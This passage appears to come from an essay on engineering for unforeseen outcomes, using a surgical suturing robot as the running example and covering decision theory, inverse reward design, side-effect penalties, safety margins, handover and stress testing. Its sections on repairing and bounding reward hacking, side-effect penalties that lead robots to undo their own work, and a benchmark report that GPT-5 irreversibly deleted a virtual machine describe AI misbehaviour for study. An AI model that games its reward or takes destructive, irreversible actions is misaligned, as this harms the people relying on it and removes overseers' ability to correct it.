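When someone discovers a new outcome, it moves from *x* to the list. One new side effect would increase the number of states in the drug example from 9 to 16. Seven of the 16 would still involve *x*, which would no longer include the new side effect.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, had already proposed a rule for revising probabilities after such a discovery, although the people in their model never expect to discover anything. Ordinary Bayesian updating removes the states that evidence rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Reverse Bayesianism adds the newly discovered states and scales down the probabilities of the old ones. Both rules preserve the ratios between the probabilities of the surviving states.

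The table below applies the rule to invented probabilities for one operation with the suturing robot.

| Outcome | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0.900 | 0.882 |
| Torn tissue | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| Broken needle | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Arm locks with needle in vessel wall | Not on the list | 0.020 |
| Undescribed outcome | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The rule doesn't determine the last two figures, so engineers have to decide how likely the new event is, and whether further surprises now seem less likely, equally likely or more likely. Karni and Vierø allow all three. When explorers found an unknown region of the Earth, fewer remained to be found, but the discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA showed scientists that they knew less than they had thought. If a single wiring mistake caused the robot's arm to lock, the engineers could reasonably lower the probability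 of *x*. They should raise it if they realise that nobody considered how a patient's breathing affects a stopped arm, because they may also have overlooked other dangers from the patient's movements.

Keeping the old ratios makes sense only if the discovery has no bearing on how likely the old outcomes are relative to each other. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) gives an example where it does. A patient has disease A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4 or C with probability 1/4. The patient then learns from the doctor that C has two variants and that tests have ruled out one of them. A should remain twice as likely as B, but C should become less likely relative to both. If the two variants were equally likely before the tests, the new probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

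Piermont's more general rule allows for this. It also places almost no restriction on the new probabilities when a discovery cuts across all the old categories. For instance, engineers might find that the force sensors in every robot had been reading too low. This could change the probabilities of torn tissue, broken needles and cut arteries by different amounts, so the engineers would have to estimate all the probabilities again.

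They might also have to ask about costs again, because a discovery could change people's attitudes to risks they already knew about. Karni and Vierø assume that it doesn't. Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk*, tested this by having participants choose between sure amounts and a lottery, before and after some of them faced lotteries with unknown outcomes. According to Karni and Vierø, that experiment gave no reason to reject the assumption, but another found that such exposure did change attitudes to risk.

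People's attitudes to the unknown can also change with each discovery. Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, concludes that nobody can draw up a complete plan in advance and be sure that it will still seem best later. A manufacturer that uses a figure for *cₓ* should therefore record when it was elicited, and elicit it again after any serious surprise.

### Aversion to ignorance

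In Karni and Vierø's formula, an undescribed outcome counts in proportion to its probability, like any other. Some people are more cautious than that about risks they don't understand. Walker and Dietz call this ignorance aversion.

Their oil trader can also bet on a racehorse, which is certain to win if it has recovered from an injury and to lose if it hasn't. The trader would rather get $100 if the horse wins than if the oil investment pays more than $1.1 million, but would also rather get $100 if the horse loses than if the investment pays $1.1 million or less. No probabilities can explain both choices, because the first implies that the horse is more likely to win than the investment is to pay more than $1.1 million, and the second implies that it is less likely. The trader prefers bets that they understand. Under standard theory, this is a mistake, but Walker and Dietz think it can be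 justified.

In their model, the decision-maker lists the states they can think of and considers a range of possible payoffs within each. They then penalize the spread within a state, which they can't explain, more heavily than the spread of an ordinary gamble. Suppose that in fragile tissue, a patient always loses 10 days of health with an old type of thread. With a new type, the patient loses either 5 or 15 days, and nobody knows what makes the difference (all figures are invented). If the engineers think 5 and 15 are equally likely, the average loss is 10 days with either thread.

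An ignorance-averse designer might square unexplained costs before averaging them. For costs of 5 and 15 days, the squares are 25 and 225, and their average is 125, equivalent to a certain cost of about 11.2 days. The new thread would then have to save another 1.2 days elsewhere to match the old one. If the designer understood the cause and was neutral towards ordinary risk, they could use the plain average of 10 days.

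There is some evidence that people behave like this. In *Deep Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Risk*, Crosetto and Filippin (2025) asked 356 people in France to choose repeatedly between a sure €15 and a card drawn from a deck whose cards were worth €20 on average. People chose the card least often when they knew neither the cards' values nor how common each value was. They chose it about 22 percentage points more often after drawing six sample cards, and about 28 points more often with full information. Individuals differed a great deal, and some of the initial reluctance may have come from pessimistic guesses about the deck rather than from a dislike of not knowing what was in it.

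Six cards were enough to remove most of the reluctance. If surgeons are similar, a few successful demonstrations could make them much more comfortable with a new robot. But they would learn almost nothing from those demonstrations about an event that happens once in 1,000 operations.

Walker and Dietz also assume that the decision-maker knows the full range of consequences, such as the most and least money an investment could return. This is roughly true of an operation on one patient, because few outcomes are much worse than the patient's death. It is less plausible for a faulty software update, which could injure patients in every hospital that installed it.

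### Objections to the number

The figure for *cₓ* reflects how much people fear the unknown, or how much it excites them, which may have little to do with how bad the next surprise will be. If people misjudge how bad a burn is, designers can ask patients who have had one. Nobody can check *cₓ* this way, because once an outcome has happened, it is no longer undescribed. An optimist and a pessimist could give figures a hundred times apart, and both could meet all seven of Karni and Vierø's conditions.

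The best reply is that designers can't avoid giving *x* a cost, because leaving it out of the formula in effect sets its cost to zero, which few people would defend. An explicit figure also makes it harder to be more cautious about one design than another for no good reason. These are good reasons to have a figure, but they don't make it accurate or settle whose attitude should count, given that the manufacturer profits from a new design and patients are the ones harmed by unforeseen outcomes.

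Fear of the unknown can also keep people from learning whether that fear is justified. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn, believing that the sun would not rise without it. The tribe never skips the ritual, so it never learns that the sun would rise anyway. Similarly, a hospital that always avoided new robots would not learn whether its fear of them was justified.

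Another objection is that a single *x* combines trivial surprises with catastrophic ones. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, points out that someone might expect good surprises from AI in radiology and bad ones from AI in warfare. One good surprise came from sildenafil, which was in trials for angina when researchers noticed the side effect that led to its main use, as Viagra.

Using only one *x* can also make reasonable people look irrational. Suppose someone prefers a first vaccine to no vaccine, and no vaccine to a second one with an identical scientific description. This person may expect a pleasant surprise from the first vaccine and an unpleasant one from the second, but an observer who records both as "vaccine" will conclude that the preferences contradict each other.

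Vierø's later model lets the value of an unknown outcome vary with the action and the state. It includes a test for whether a person has more than one kind of unknown outcome in mind. The observer finds two actions whose known results are identical in every state except one, where both lead to an unknown outcome. If the person prefers one of the actions, they must expect different kinds of unknown outcome from the two. The test can't show how many kinds they have in mind, because they would value any intermediate kind the same as some gamble between the best and the worst.

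This flexibility makes the model more realistic but less useful to a designer. A manufacturer can no longer obtain one figure for *cₓ* and apply it to every design. It could also justify almost any choice between two new designs by claiming that one would have worse unforeseen outcomes.

The probability *pₓ* is also a problem. In Karni and Vierø's model it is a personal belief, which people reveal through their bets. Statisticians can estimate the chance of a new type of event from how often new types have appeared so far, and *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) shows that the best-known rules for doing this are consistent with reverse Bayesianism. But these rules assume that the process producing the events stays much the same. Redesigning a robot may change that process, and the new robot has no record at first. Designers may still be able to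 agree that a robot with many new parts is more likely to surprise them than one that surgeons have used for ten years, even if they can't agree on either probability.

### The break-even cost

Because of these problems, designers often do better to work out how high *cₓ* would have to be to change their decision than to choose a value for it.

In an invented example, the known outcomes of an old robot design cost an average of 10 lost days of health per patient, and the chance of an undescribed outcome is 0.001. A new design reduces the known cost to 8 days, but its chance of an undescribed outcome is 0.01. The new design is better if

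8 + 0.01cₓ < 10 + 0.001cₓ

which simplifies to 0.009*cₓ* < 2, or *cₓ* < 222 days.

The designers now have to judge whether an undescribed outcome would cost less than 222 days on average. In an earlier invented example, a piece of needle left in the patient cost 500 days, so the new design is better only if the average undescribed outcome is less than half as bad as that.

Surgeons can also consider the mix of surprises instead of imagining an average one. Suppose a death counts as 11,000 days lost, about 30 years, and every surprise is either fatal or harmless. The average then reaches 222 days when about 2% of surprises are fatal. Surgeons may find it easier to discuss whether more than 1 surprise in 50 would kill the patient than to put a cost on "none of the above".

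A very cautious designer might follow a model by Shiri Alon, which Walker and Dietz summarise. It assumes that an action's result in an unforeseen state is the worst it has in any other state. If both designs can kill a patient, this makes *cₓ* 11,000 days. The old design then costs 21 days per patient and the new one 118, so the old one is clearly better.

In general, when the new design has lower known costs but a higher chance of surprises,

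break-even cost = (known cost of old − known cost of new) / (pₓ of new − pₓ of old)

The result is sensitive to the probabilities, which are the weakest part of the calculation. The table changes only the new design's chance of an undescribed outcome and keeps the other figures from the example.

| Chance of an undescribed outcome with the new design | Break-even cost in days |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 2,000 |
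| 0.005 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 222 |
| 0.05 | 41 |

Engineers are unlikely to know this chance to within a factor of five, so the calculation will often not settle which design to choose. It is most useful when the break-even cost is extreme. If the break-even cost of an undescribed outcome for one patient were a million days, or about 90 deaths, the designers could safely choose the new design. If both designs had the same chance of an undescribed outcome, at the same cost, *x* would cancel out.

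The calculation can also show whether it matters if the two designs have different kinds of surprise. In the original example, if the old design's surprises were harmless, the new design's could cost up to 200 days on average before the old design became the better choice. If the old design's surprises cost 1,000 days each, that limit would rise to 300 days. The old design has so few surprises that their cost makes little difference, so the designers can concentrate on the new design's surprises.

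When the choice is close, changing the design may help more than arguing about *cₓ*. Halving the extra chance of a surprise from 0.009 to 0.0045 would double the break-even cost to 444 days. The designers could also make surprises less harmful, for example by making sure a surgeon can always take over. If that kept the average cost of a surprise to 100 days with either design, the new design would cost 9 days per patient and the old one 10.1.

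## Designing for situations the cost function does not cover

A break-even cost helps designers choose between robots before anyone uses them. Once a robot is in use, it may encounter something its cost function doesn't cover, and its controller still has to act. An ordinary controller treats the missing cost as zero. Designers can make the controller rely less on its cost function, penalize it for changing its surroundings, or build the robot so that a bad decision does less damage.

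### Treating the written costs as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a pot of gold. Alice expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function favours short routes and dirt paths. The robot later comes to a field of lava and drives into it because the function does not penalize lava.

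Their remedy is to treat the written function as evidence about what Alice wanted. She probably wrote a function that works well in the places she had in mind. A penalty for lava would have changed nothing there, so its absence is no sign that she doesn't mind lava. In terms of costs (the original uses rewards), the assumption is

P(written function | intended function) ∝ e^(−βK)

Here *K* is the cost that the intended function assigns to the behaviour the written function produces in the training environment. A larger *β* means more confidence in the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended function.

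In an invented example, the suturing robot's designers chose between two cost functions. In training, the one they chose produces careful sewing (1 tear in 300 seconds), and the other produces fast sewing (3 tears in 200 seconds). Each second costs 0.01, and a tear costs either 2 or 0.2, which seemed equally likely at first. If a tear costs 2, careful sewing costs 5 in total and fast sewing costs 8. With *β* = 1, the designers would then have chosen the careful function with probability e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁸), or 95%. If a tear costs 0.2, the totals are 3.2 and 2.6, and the probability is only 35%. Their choice therefore raises the probability that a tear costs 2 from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.35) = 73%.

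Then the robot encounters surgical mesh from an old hernia repair, which never appeared in its training. A stitch through the mesh might damage it, a cost of 5, or hold unusually well, a benefit of 5.

| Cost of a tear | Cost of a stitch through mesh | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 25% | 36% |
| 2 | −5 | 25% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 25% | 14% |
| 0.2 | −5 | 25% | 14% |

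The written function is evidence about the cost of tears but not of mesh, so the two possible costs of mesh remain equally likely. Their average is zero, so a controller that minimized expected cost would sew through the mesh as if it weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample possible cost functions and choose the plan that does best under the worst of them. With this method, the robot would spend up to 500 extra seconds to avoid the mesh.

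The experiments used grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. In the easy version, the robot had a separate signal for each type of terrain, including lava, which it reliably avoided. In a harder version, it had only 50 raw measurements for each square, and Alice had fitted her rewards to 1,000 samples of familiar terrain. The robot still did nearly as well. It did much worse when software first sorted every square into a familiar category, because inferring from those categories made it harder to tell which rewards were uncertain.

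Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, and they suggest having it ask the designer about surprises. Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point. If every possible function gives the starting position the same score, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. This is safe for a robot on a lawn, but not for one with a needle halfway through a blood vessel. Comparing plans with typical behaviour in training worked better in their tests.

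The inference also can't help unless one of the possible functions is close to the true one. If the robot's measurements don't distinguish mesh from tissue, none of the functions will either.

### From grid maps to real robots

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) applies the same idea to robot motion planning. Designers write a separate reward function for each environment, and the program combines these functions as independent evidence. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) applies the approach to simulated driving.

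Much of the recent work no longer assumes that the written function is good in training. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a flawed function and train a controller on it. People compare its runs with those of a safer reference controller, and the program learns a correction from these comparisons, mainly by lowering scores that were too high. On standard simulated tasks, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch. The method can correct only behaviour that somebody has seen, so it could correct for mesh only if mesh appeared in one of the runs.

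Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst reward function that still has a correlation *r* with the written one. They measure the correlation over the situations that a reference controller visits. They prove that a new controller's true improvement over the reference is at least

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

*G* is the improvement as measured by the written function, and *D* measures how far the new controller's behaviour departs from the reference. Rewards are in standard deviations. If *G* is 2 and *D* is 5, the lower bound on the improvement is 1.36 when *r* is 0.9. When *r* is 0.4, the bound is −0.12, so the new controller might be worse than the old one.

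Across five simulated tasks, including traffic control and insulin dosing, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier approach. But its guarantee covers only controllers that never enter a situation the reference controller avoids. If a controller does enter one, the worst possible reward has no lower limit. Such runs matter most for unforeseen outcomes, but Liu and colleagues left them out of their scores, reported separately how often they happened, and named these situations as a problem for future work.

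Learned reward functions have the same weakness. *GIFT* (2026) warns that they may respond unpredictably when a scene contains something new. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot work out which features of a task its demonstrations left unclear, explain this in words and request a demonstration. They tested this method in simulation and with people and a real robot arm, and it recovered the intended rewards better than random questions did. This is a real step beyond grid maps, but the method starts from demonstrations instead of a written cost function, and mistakes in tabletop tasks do little harm.

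### Charging for changes to the world

The second approach gives every change a default cost. A robot that carries a box across a room shouldn't break a vase on the way, and designers would rather not list every object it might break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the penalty in a form that amounts to

total cost = task cost + β × d(current state, baseline state)

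Here *d* measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and *β* (unrelated to the earlier *β*) sets how heavily that movement is penalized. *β* should be high enough that the robot walks round the vase, but low enough that a cooking robot will still break eggs for an omelette. Choosing the baseline is difficult.

| Baseline | The robot pays for differences from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
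| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | The robot prevents changes that other people make |
| Inaction | The world if it had never acted | The robot undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped only its latest action | Harm that inaction would also cause costs nothing |

Krakovna and colleagues built a small test for each of the first two failures. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. When the robot was penalized for changes from the starting state, it took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. This happened with each of two measures of change that were otherwise successful. Without any penalty, the robot usually left the sushi alone. A suturing robot with this penalty might get in the way of a surgeon's incision.

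In the other test, the robot earned points for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. With the inaction baseline, several versions of the penalty made the robot collect the points and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. By the same logic, a surgical robot could stop a bleed and then let it start again.

The stepwise baseline avoided both failures, provided the penalty compared predicted futures as well as present states. Otherwise, putting a vase on the belt would incur no penalty, because the vase breaks only later. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road crashes if it does nothing. The baseline is then a crash, so the car is not penalized for spilling coffee over the passenger. A suturing robot has the same problem whenever stopping would let the patient's breathing tear the tissue against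 the needle.

The measure of change also matters. A penalty that asks only whether the robot can get back to the baseline is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the options lost:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

The sum runs over all *N* states, and in the simplest case *R* is 1 if the robot can still reach state *s* and 0 if it can't. If a tied knot makes 1 of 10 states unreachable and a cut artery makes 6 unreachable, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.6. A related measure, attainable utility, is based on how much an action changes the robot's ability to pursue a range of other goals.

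Neither measure contains any information about what hurts people. Cutting a spare length of thread is as irreversible as cutting a nerve, and cutting the nerve incurs a larger penalty only if it closes off more states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from people. This would work, but it requires the elicitation that the penalty was meant to avoid. They also chose *β* by trying values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which a real designer wouldn't have in usable form. The exact calculation compares all pairs of states, which means 10⁴⁰ pairs for the suturing robot.

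Weighting a penalty too heavily can make a machine useless. *RLVP* (2026) penalizes broken rules instead of changes to the world, and a robot can avoid that penalty by doing nothing. Training on the penalty alone cut task success to zero in every run.

Side effects are now a practical problem for software agents. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a test of AI agents on business software, OpenAI's GPT-5 deleted a virtual machine by mistake and could not undo the deletion. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to agents that edit code, replacing the calculation over states with scores from several evaluators. This extends the penalty beyond grid maps, but to software, where a cautious default such as "change nothing" is usually easy to define.

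Researchers still disagree about the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction, so the machine is penalized only once for each action and never for doing nothing. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare the result with a world in which nobody deployed the machine. They add a second reference point, the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with human preferences. If, for illustration, the first world is worth 100 and the second 0, a robot that leaves a world worth 99 has done minor damage, such as breaking a vase, while one that leaves a world worth 10 has undone most of what people had built. This definition is meant for proving theorems, and a controller could not calculate it as a penalty. But it suggests that a sensible baseline for the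 suturing robot is an operation in which a surgeon sews by hand.

### Removing hazards and adding margins

Engineers protected people from unforeseen events long before reward functions existed. Möller and Hansson sorted 24 safety principles into four groups, none of which requires a cost for each outcome: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. An airship without hydrogen can't explode, whatever the ignition source. If a suturing robot's arm physically can't reach beyond the wound, it can't puncture an organ elsewhere, even if its software fails in a way nobody imagined. For learned models, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend leaving out inputs that don't causally affect the result and using models that people can inspect. Otherwise, if every artery in the training videos happened to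 lie under a blue drape, a controller might learn to look for the drape instead of the artery.

Safety reserves can be factors, which multiply the expected requirement, or margins, which add to it. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the greatest load its engineers expect. Hansson lists five things that safety factors guard against: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, a wrong theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Probabilities can partly describe the first two, but nobody can reliably estimate them for the other three.

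Suppose tissue normally tears when a suturing robot's thread pulls with a force of 4 newtons, and the designers limit the robot to 2 (invented figures). The limit protects a patient whose tissue tears at 2.5 newtons, whether the cause is age, a drug or a disease the designers didn't know about. A safety margin like this can cover many unforeseen causes at once if they all lead to harm through the same quantity, here force. The force limit doesn't protect against harms that don't involve force, such as an infection.

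A fail-safe machine stays safe when something stops working. A steam boiler's valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and a dead man's handle stops a train if the driver collapses. Procedural safeguards, such as training, audits and warnings, instead depend on people carrying them out.

Hansson also stresses independent barriers. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay, and bury them deep in rock chosen to slow any leak. The usual calculations suggest that not all three barriers are needed, but the canister might fail for a reason nobody has considered. Extra barriers help little if one cause can defeat them all. With the suturing robot, a blurred camera image could mislead both the controller and the surgeon. A software limit and an alarm that use the same camera are therefore closer to one barrier than two. A mechanical stop adds a second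 barrier because it doesn't depend on the camera.

### The lifeboat argument

Hansson imagines a ship whose lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they saved. This example is the clearest case for keeping a barrier that fails a cost-benefit test. The argument for keeping the lifeboats has three premises.

1. The risk analysis may be wrong, for example because the analysts missed a way for the ship to sink.
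2. The analysts can't accurately correct their figures for their own possible mistakes.
3. If they are wrong and there are no lifeboats, the result may be a disaster.

Hansson uses the Titanic to argue that improving a system's first safety barrier does not justify weakening its last. The ship's hull had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger, and people believed it couldn't sink. It carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board, and about 1,500 people died.

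One objection is that the same premises would justify a second set of lifeboats, and a third. Any calculation may be wrong, including the calculation that a precaution is harmless. In 1915, the steamer Eastland rolled over beside its dock in Chicago, and 844 people died. The ship was already unstable, and its owners had recently made it more top-heavy by adding lifeboats and rafts. Precautions also take money and time. If extra safeguards made robotic surgery so expensive that hospitals treated fewer patients, some people would be worse off.

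A break-even calculation can also help. Suppose lifeboats cost $2 million, would save 2,000 people if the ship sank, and the calculated chance of sinking is 1 in a million. The cost per expected life saved is then $1 billion, which is Hansson's figure. Suppose also that the chance of sinking is 1 in 100 if the analysis is wrong. At the US government's value of $14.2 million per life, the lifeboats are worth buying if the analysis has more than about a 0.7% chance of being wrong.

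Hansson could fairly object that nobody knows figures like 0.7% and 1 in 100, but few engineers would claim to be 99.3% sure of an analysis of a new kind of ship. The argument is persuasive when a barrier is cheap and the loss it guards against is very large. It gets weaker as the barrier costs more or introduces dangers of its own. For the suturing robot, ordinary needles and clamps within reach of a surgeon who can use them are a cheap backup, as lifeboats are for a ship, but a complete spare robot in every theatre probably isn't worth the cost.

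### Handing over to a person

Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a form of safe failure for learned models called the reject option. When a model can't make a reliable prediction, it gives no prediction, and a person usually decides instead. It is difficult to get the model to withhold predictions at the right time.

A common trigger is distance from the decision boundary, the line where a model switches from one answer to another. Suppose a model tells blood vessels from fat by brightness. In the training images, vessels mostly score below 5 and fat mostly scores above 5, with some overlap in the middle and nothing above 10. The model gives the probability of fat as

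1 / (1 + e^(5 − brightness))

At a brightness of 5.5, the probability is 62%, so handing over makes sense. At 8, it is 95%. If glare from a metal clip raises the brightness to 30, it is above 99.999999%. The model assigns the glare a higher probability than any piece of fat it was trained on, although its training data included nothing so bright.

Distance from the boundary is a reasonable guide where there are plenty of training examples, because there the boundary runs through the region where the two classes overlap. Where there are no examples, the boundary's position depends only on the model's assumptions. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommend always sending rare combinations of features to a person. In this example, the robot should hand over because 30 is far from all the training data, regardless of its distance from the boundary.

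This trigger has weaknesses too. If it went off by mistake on 1% of ordinary stitches, 18% of operations with 20 stitches would have at least one false alarm, and surgeons might start to ignore it, as pilots do with needless alerts. It also detects only what the sensors measure, so a patient on blood thinners may look exactly like the patients in the training data.

Designers also cannot assume that a model will learn to ask for help by itself. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes language-model agents trained partly on examples of mistakes. None of the trained versions learned to ask when a new task left it unclear which contact the user meant.

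Handing control to a person also takes time. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that when decisions take milliseconds, the only workable options resemble a dead man's switch, which stops the machine in some reasonable way. A surgeon may need several seconds to look up, understand the problem and take the controls. During those seconds, the robot needs a default behavior that is safe in whatever situation triggered the handover.

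### When the safe default does harm

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its designers intended after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She was seriously injured.

Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the car's side, and so made the car pull over instead of staying put. The woman's legs were visible in one camera's view, but the software failed to classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that some kind of impact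 had occurred, and would not have driven on without checking.

Pulling over is usually a sensible default, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block a fire engine, which San Francisco's fire department had complained about that year. Here it was dangerous only because a person was under the car. The software selected the default using the same incorrect model of its surroundings that made a safe default necessary, so the fallback was not independent of the failure it was supposed to contain.

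Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in November 2023. It told the US road safety regulator in its recall report that the updated software would have kept the car still in this case. It also estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, there would have been about a 90% chance of no such collision in a million miles of testing.

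Always staying still can also be unsafe, since a stationary car can be resting on somebody. Designers have to examine a default like any other command, by asking when it would be unsafe and whether the machine could detect that. For the suturing robot, "stop" might mean holding still before the needle touches the patient, yielding to the tissue while the needle is inside, and keeping hold of the thread once the stitch is through. Because the camera may have caused the problem, the robot should choose between these responses using another sensor, such as a force sensor in the needle-holder.

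## Choosing which outcomes to examine first and when to stop

The designers of a suturing robot could spend years studying its event types, defaults and costs, so they need a way to decide what to examine next. A simple way to start is to multiply each event type's highest plausible probability by its highest plausible cost. The figures below are invented.

| Event type | Highest plausible probability per operation | Highest plausible cost in days | Product |
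|---|---|---|---|
| Arm locks with needle in vessel wall | 0.0003 | 11,000 | 3.3 |
| Needle cuts artery | 0.0001 | 11,000 | 1.1 |
| Needle tip breaks off | 0.001 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Thread tears tissue | 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Robot drops thread | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Under the most pessimistic assumptions, dropped threads account for only 0.005 days per operation, so the team can skip studying them. The team examines the locked arm first, although nobody has seen it happen. It may be rarer than a broken needle, but the team doesn't know yet, and a week of study could lower the limit a great deal. If the team ranked events by its best estimates, it might put off the ones it understands least. Unlike a risk matrix, the list also shows how much the events' limits differ.

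The products are useful only for setting priorities, because multiplying two pessimistic figures exaggerates the risk. Adding up the column would exaggerate it further. Anyone can also move an event they worry about to the top by proposing an extreme cost, so a fair rule is that whoever adds an event must describe how it could happen. The team can then begin with a quick check, which is often enough to lower the limit.

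### The value of information

A high-ranking event isn't always worth studying, because the answer may not change what the designers do. The value of information is the expected saving from learning an uncertain number before making a decision:

value of information = lowest expected cost now − average of the lowest expected costs after learning the number

Suppose the designers can make a stopped arm yield to the tissue. This prevents the locked-arm event but makes stitches slightly less accurate, causing a loss of 0.2 days per operation. With a rigid arm, each locked-arm event causes an average loss of 2,000 days. The engineers think there is a 75% chance that the event's rate is 1 in 100,000 operations and a 25% chance that it is 3 in 10,000. These figures are invented.

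| Frequency of locked arm | Cost with rigid arm | Cost with yielding arm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (75% likely) | 0.02 | 0.2 | Rigid |
| 3 in 10,000 (25% likely) | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yielding |
| Weighted average | 0.165 | 0.2 | Rigid |

Given what they know now, the designers should keep the rigid arm, which has an expected loss of 0.165 days per operation. If they could learn the true frequency first, they would choose the better arm in each case, and the expected loss would fall to 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.065 days. The information is therefore worth 0.1 days per operation, or 5,000 days over 50,000 operations, and the designers shouldn't give up more than that to get it. A simulation study that gave the right answer 90% of the time would be worth about three-quarters as much.

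Other studies would not help with this decision. If the two arms cut arteries equally often, a better estimate of that rate could not change the choice, even though a cut artery is second on the list.

Designers cannot use this calculation to put a value on studying an event that nobody has listed, so they should keep part of the budget for open-ended searches. A simulator is usually the cheapest and safest place to run these searches.

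### Simulating rare events

The obvious method is to run the simulator many times under realistic conditions and count the bad results. If an event has probability *p*, the typical error in the estimate after *n* runs, as a fraction of *p*, is about

relative error = 1 / √(n × p)

For a relative error of 10%, the designers need to see the event about 100 times (*n* × *p* = 100). For a one-in-a-million event, that takes 100 million runs, or more than three years at one run per second.

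Importance sampling reduces this number by making the event more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. Let *p(x)* be the real probability of a run *x* and *q(x)* its probability in the altered simulator. Let *I(x)* be 1 if the run ends in the event and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

(1/n) × [I(x₁) × p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + I(xₙ) × p(xₙ)/q(xₙ)]

In an invented example, the needle cuts an artery whenever the camera image blurs and the patient moves at the same moment. Blurring and movement are independent, and each happens in 1 of 1,000 operations, so the probability of a cut is one in a million. The designers alter the simulator so that each happens in half of the runs. About 75 of 300 runs will then have both. Each of those 75 runs counts as (0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004 of a cut, and 75 × 0.000004 / 300 gives the correct probability of one in a million. The relative error is again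 10%, but after 300 runs instead of 100 million.

The method works this well only if the designers know what causes the event. Suppose a worn gripper also cuts an artery in 2 of every million operations, and the designers left the frequency of worn grippers unchanged. The 300 runs would almost certainly not include one. The estimate would still be about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%, although the true figure would be three in a million.

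Designers can estimate expected cost in the same way by replacing *I(x)* with the cost of the run. The error is smallest when the altered simulator produces each run in proportion to its probability times its cost, so even rough cost estimates can help designers decide which conditions to make more common.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing doesn't require designers to guess the causes in advance. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) extended the work.

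Their simulator moves the aircraft forward one second at a time, and a random-number seed determines what the pilots do next. Instead of leaving the seeds to chance, a search program chooses them to get the highest score. The score for a complete path is

sum of log(probability of each step) + bonus for a near collision

If there is no near collision, the program subtracts the miss distance (how close the aircraft came to each other) instead of adding the bonus. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among paths that end in a near collision, the most likely path scores highest. Without the logarithms, the program might return only far-fetched failures, such as a pilot swerving into another aircraft.

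The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure. In the first version of the formula, every path without a near collision scored minus infinity. A path that missed by 600 feet scored the same as one that missed by five miles, so the program was searching largely at random.

The program doesn't need access to the internal workings of ACAS X. It builds a tree of possible choices and follows promising branches more often, while still trying less-explored ones. To return to an earlier moment, it restarts the simulation and replays the same random seeds.

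The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Ordinary random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In several of the two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, and the pilot then followed an instruction to climb while already below the other aircraft. Most of the failures had more than one cause.

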